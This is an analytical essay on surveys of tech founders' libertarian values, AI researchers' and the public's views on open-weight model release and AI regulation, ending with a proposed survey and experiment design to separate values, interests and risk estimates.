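Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed technology entrepreneurs in the last week of February 2017 for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry. After small pilot surveys, they registered their predictions and invited 4,245 people who had not been in the pilots. The 691 who replied (16 percent) were mostly millionaires. The researchers surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public in the same week.

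Only 23.5 percent of founders were libertarians in the strict sense of wanting to live in a society where the government does nothing except provide defense and police protection. The share was 68.4 percent among Republican donors and 5.1 percent among Democratic donors.

Agreement with that statement is a rough measure of ideology, because 43.8 percent of ordinary Democrats agreed with it too. On another question, 90 percent of ordinary Democrats wanted the government to tax the wealthy to fund social programs. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them endorsed two incompatible positions. The second question is probably the better guide, since it made people choose one of four policies. These are the percentages that chose each:

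| | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programs | 17.9 | 62.6 | 2.8 |
| Tax the wealthy for social programs, without tight regulation | 60.1 | 34.7 | 20.9 |
| Regulate business tightly, without the tax | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Neither | 19.3 | 1.5 | 74.7 |

Nearly four in five founders opposed tight regulation, but only about one in five also opposed redistribution. Eighty-two percent supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and the same share thought the government should make it easier to fire workers. Many founders thus shared the market-libertarian objection to regulators while rejecting most of the libertarian program.

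Although founders disliked regulation, 82 percent favored gun control. Someone can distrust rules for taxis and employers and still want to limit who may own a weapon. The researchers did not ask about AI models, which founders could see as ordinary products or as something closer to guns.

The survey is almost ten years old. In 2016, 75 percent of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton and 9 percent had supported Donald Trump. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in 2024, but two famous investors are weak evidence about thousands of founders. Founders who switched to the Republicans would not have had to change their minds about regulation, because founders' views on it in 2017 were already close to those of Republican donors.

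### Evidence that values matter as well as interests

Broockman and colleagues tested whether founders oppose regulation simply because it costs them money. They asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Ninety-three percent of founders defended Uber, and 96 percent defended the florists, even though they gained nothing from florists' prices. About 60 percent of the public, Democrats and Republicans alike, thought the florists were being unfair.

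A second experiment tested the claim that government regulation of business does more harm than good, replacing "business" for some respondents with the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry. When the claim was about technology, founders' agreement rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.46 points for Democratic donors. If founders had mainly been protecting their own industry, their agreement should have risen more than the donors' did.

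Founders agreed less when the claim was about drug companies. Their average fell by 0.37 points to about 2.2, on the disagreeing side of the scale. Drug companies must show that a product is safe before selling it. The question did not mention this requirement, but the answers are a reason to doubt that founders would automatically reject pre-release testing for AI.

Some of these values seem to form before people have companies to protect. In March 2018 the researchers surveyed students at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Fifty-seven percent of computer science students, about the same share as among founders, wanted redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 percent of biology students. The computer science students may have been thinking of their future careers, but that would not explain why they also sided with florists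 and supported taxes on the wealthy.

Broockman and colleagues accept that interests matter as well as values, and that their evidence does not firmly establish cause. Their experiments also did not test cases where a founder's values conflicted with a large financial interest. Open weights create that conflict for someone who believes in free software but owns shares in a company that sells a closed model.

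### What AI researchers think about openness and risk

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 replies to a survey emailed to almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers, in June and July 2024. Most respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. The questionnaire did not define the term, so some may have meant open weights and others a stricter standard.

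Two-thirds of the researchers also agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Even if only just over half supported open source, at least a sixth of respondents must have held both views. These researchers would find it hard to support either open-source licenses that disclaim all liability or a law that stopped developers from publishing at all.

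Researchers have interests of their own, since more than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations, where people need models that they can study but cannot afford to train. AI companies gain if they can train on any public text or image, yet 43 percent of researchers in industry thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, close to the 47 percent in universities. Industry researchers were more likely than university researchers to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Comparing the two groups' answers on open source would test more directly whether employers influence views on release.

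When asked in the survey to name their biggest worry, 10.6 percent of researchers mentioned malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse and 3.4 percent existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about losing their job next year, so the last figure does not show that researchers consider extinction very unlikely.

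Asking researchers for probabilities gives a very different impression. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. The criticism is fair, but asking people for their single greatest worry is no substitute for asking them to estimate risk. Neither survey asked how much danger publishing weights would add.

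In the UCL results, respondents who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely than doubters to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These answers may have come from different people within the group, so the group averages don't show that fear of AI makes people want it developed faster.

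Researchers who supported open release in the 2024 survey were judging much weaker models than today's, which limits what the survey can show about openness now. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the researchers answered before reasoning models arrived. They also answered before DeepSeek published R1, and two years before open models could attack a simulated company network.

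The r/LocalLLaMA study has no comparable figure for people who run open models themselves, because it counted passages of text instead of people.

### What the comments to NTIA can show

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report from the UCL project by O'Donovan, Gurakan, Wu and colleagues, found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning they were more willing to consult people about how to use AI than about what to build. In an NTIA consultation in early 2024, the US government did ask the public about releasing weights.

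In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) counted 326 comments after removing the duplicates. Individuals sent 241 of them, companies 30, and think tanks and research groups 25. The rest came from non-profits, trade associations and a few others. Most commenters supported open-source systems, although many also described risks.

These comments are not representative of American opinion. Aaronson found that most of the people who identified themselves had a direct stake in the subject, as engineers, artists or employees of AI companies, and that hardly any consumers took part. NTIA did little to publicize the consultation. Its head promoted it in a speech at a Washington think tank on March 21, six days before the deadline. Most people answered only one or two of the notice's 52 questions. Eighty-one individuals commented anonymously, so nobody can check whether their jobs might explain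 their views.

Differences in how likely people are to comment can reverse the apparent balance of opinion. Suppose 23 percent of the public supports open release, 47 percent opposes it and the rest have no view. If supporters are ten times as likely as opponents to send a comment, 83 percent of the comments that take a side will be in favor.

The figures of 23 and 47 percent come from a YouGov survey of 1,128 people, which Aaronson cites. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, published it in September 2023. The survey asked whether "we" should open-source powerful AI models, and 30 percent did not know. It shows that many favorable comments are compatible with a skeptical public, but it does not prove that supporters were ten times as likely to write to NTIA, because its respondents were answering a different question.

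The comments are still useful as arguments. A company that hosts models may correctly identify a burden of regulation even if that burden would fall on the company itself. But NTIA wrote almost nothing about the comments in its final report, so it is hard to tell whether any of them influenced its advice to monitor open models without restricting them.

### How wording changes the public's answer

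The 2023 poll summarized the dispute before asking for an opinion. According to its summary, supporters of open source wanted to spread the power and benefits of AI beyond a few companies, while opponents feared that criminals and others could use the models to build biological weapons and spread propaganda. The summary presented both sides, but a biological weapon is much easier to picture than a fairer distribution of power. The poll did not mention patients' privacy, lower costs or help for defenders. It also defined open-source models by their public code, without mentioning weights.

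A month later OpenUK, an industry body for open technology, reported that 83 percent of business professionals thought open AI models were important for transparency and security in business processes and technical infrastructure. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a manager could want to inspect the model that handles the company's invoices and also oppose publishing one that could help make a weapon.

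Newer polls show strong support for testing. In June, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) found that 89 percent of adults wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that people in both parties supported a federal AI agency and a government-designed test.

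The Verasight figures probably exaggerate how settled these opinions are. The results show no undecided respondents on the questions about reviewing and blocking systems, but about a third or more chose "not sure" or a similar answer on the questions that offered it. If 30 percent had been undecided, as in the 2023 poll, and the rest had divided in the same way, support for the power to block a release would have been 56 percent. The poll also took place a week after the government's order on Mythos and Fable, when both models were offline. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether Anthropic's model was safe, 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation.

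Many people share the market libertarians' suspicion of regulatory capture. In the Verasight poll, 43 percent thought the AI industry's proposed rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Yet at least 23 percent must have suspected the industry's proposals and still supported a federal power to block releases.

*Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll by the free-speech group FIRE, found that 72 percent were at least somewhat concerned about AI. The same share were concerned about the government regulating what people express with it, so at least 44 percent had both concerns. The concern about regulation gives some support to the cyberlibertarian argument based on users' rights. But the question was about speech that people make with AI, and a person can want that speech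 protected and still accept government testing of the model.

Polls from the autumn show that people who fear AI do not necessarily want to restrict it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents in a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether the United States should slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and many Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. Two people who see the same level of danger can therefore disagree about slowing down because one worries more about China.

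Other polls found agreement about broad aims. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent thought AI was moving too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Such misuse is also the main fear about open weights.

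These are the questions that come closest to the release of weights:

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | 1,128 people | Should we open-source powerful AI models? | 23% support, 47% oppose |
| OpenUK | October 2023 | Business professionals | Are open models important for transparency and security? | 83% yes |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Should advanced models be open source? | Most agree |
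| FIRE | January 2026 | 1,000 Americans | Are you concerned about regulation of expression that uses AI? | 72% at least somewhat |
| Verasight | June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Should the government be able to block a risky system? | 80% support |

The table does not show a trend, because the population and the question change from row to row. Only the first and third questions are about open release. A person could answer yes to every question in the last four rows without contradiction. They could want advanced models to be open source, worry about censorship, and still want the government to block the rare model that fails a test.

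### A survey that could separate the explanations

None of these results links people's politics to both how much risk they think releasing weights adds and their view on release. The closest may be a 2025 study, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which Bao and colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about AI's risks and benefits and examined whether their answers were linked to political ideology. About 41 percent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. Knowing that a scientist fears AI would not be enough to predict their view on open weights, so a good survey also has to ask about benefits.

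A direct test would need to measure four things in the same people, along with the benefits they expect:

- **Tradition.** The questions should avoid AI, so that people's views on weights do not influence the measure. Researchers could ask whether the government may stop someone from publishing encryption code, whether car owners should be free to change the software in their cars, and whether florists may raise their prices on holidays. These correspond roughly to cyberlibertarianism, the open-source tradition and market libertarianism.
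- **Interest.** Respondents would report how much of their income and savings depends on open models, closed models or chips.
- **Added risk.** Respondents would read about a particular model and forecast the harm over the next five years with and without publication of its weights.
- **Release.** Respondents would choose between free publication, publication after a test, access for approved researchers only, and no release. A separate question would ask whether the law should enforce their choice, since many people want developers to be careful without wanting a regulator.

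The sample should include enough people whose political tradition and estimate of AI risk would lead them to different views on releasing weights. Readers of Astral Codex Ten and of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, probably include many who distrust regulators but take AI risk seriously. Effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good, might too. Members of r/LocalLLaMA would add people who use open models every day. Researchers should invite a random sample from each group where they can, because an open link would attract the most committed members, as NTIA's consultation did.

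The first analysis would estimate an equation:

Support for restriction = a + b × tradition + c × interest + d × added risk + e × benefits

Here *d* is how much more restriction people want for each step up in their risk estimate, among people with the same tradition, interests and view of the benefits. The other letters work the same way, except *a*, which is the starting level.

A simplified example with invented figures shows what this can and cannot settle. Suppose 80 percent of libertarians and 40 percent of other people think release adds little risk. These are the shares of each group that support a compulsory test:

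| | Think added risk is low | Think added risk is high | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| Everyone else | 30% | 70% | 54% |

The groups differ by 26 points overall. Among people with the same risk estimate, they differ by 10 points, which could be a direct effect of the libertarian tradition. The other 16 points arise because fewer libertarians think the risk is high. The equation cannot show whether those libertarians judged the evidence differently or played down the danger because they dislike regulation.

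An experiment could test whether libertarians' and other people's positions on releasing model weights depend on risk. Researchers would tell a random half of the respondents that a model raised novices' success rate at a difficult laboratory task from 5 to 6 percent, and tell the other half that it raised the rate from 5 to 30 percent. All respondents would then say what the developer should do with the weights. If the larger figure changed libertarians' answers about as much as other people's, both groups' positions would depend on risk, at least in this case.

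If libertarians barely responded, the researchers would need to look at the libertarians' forecasts of harm. Some might accept that the second model is much more dangerous and still defend its publication, which would mean they hold a principle that doesn't depend on risk. Others might leave their forecasts unchanged because they don't trust the test. Better evidence might persuade the second group but not the first.

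Building on the florist experiment, researchers could have some respondents read about a machine that makes DNA instead of an AI model, with identical test results. Someone who would restrict the machine but not the model probably does not object to regulators in general. Attachment to open software or a financial interest in AI would be a more likely explanation. To test for financial interest more directly, researchers could vary whether the model's publisher supplies or competes with the respondent's employer.

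The experiment would need a fairly large sample. With 1,000 people divided equally between two political groups and two test results, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' responses would be about 12 percentage points. An experiment of that size could detect a group that ignores the evidence, but not one that only slightly resists it. Getting 1,000 founders would take about 6,250 invitations at the 2017 survey's 16 percent response rate, and getting 1,000 AI researchers would take about 13,000 at the UCL survey's 7.6 percent rate.

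People may also answer differently about a hypothetical model than about a real one their company is about to publish, so researchers could survey the same people every year and again after a major release or attack. They should pay particular attention to people who change jobs. If someone leaves a university for a company that sells closed models and then turns against open release without changing their forecasts of harm, the new employer is a more likely cause than new evidence about risk.
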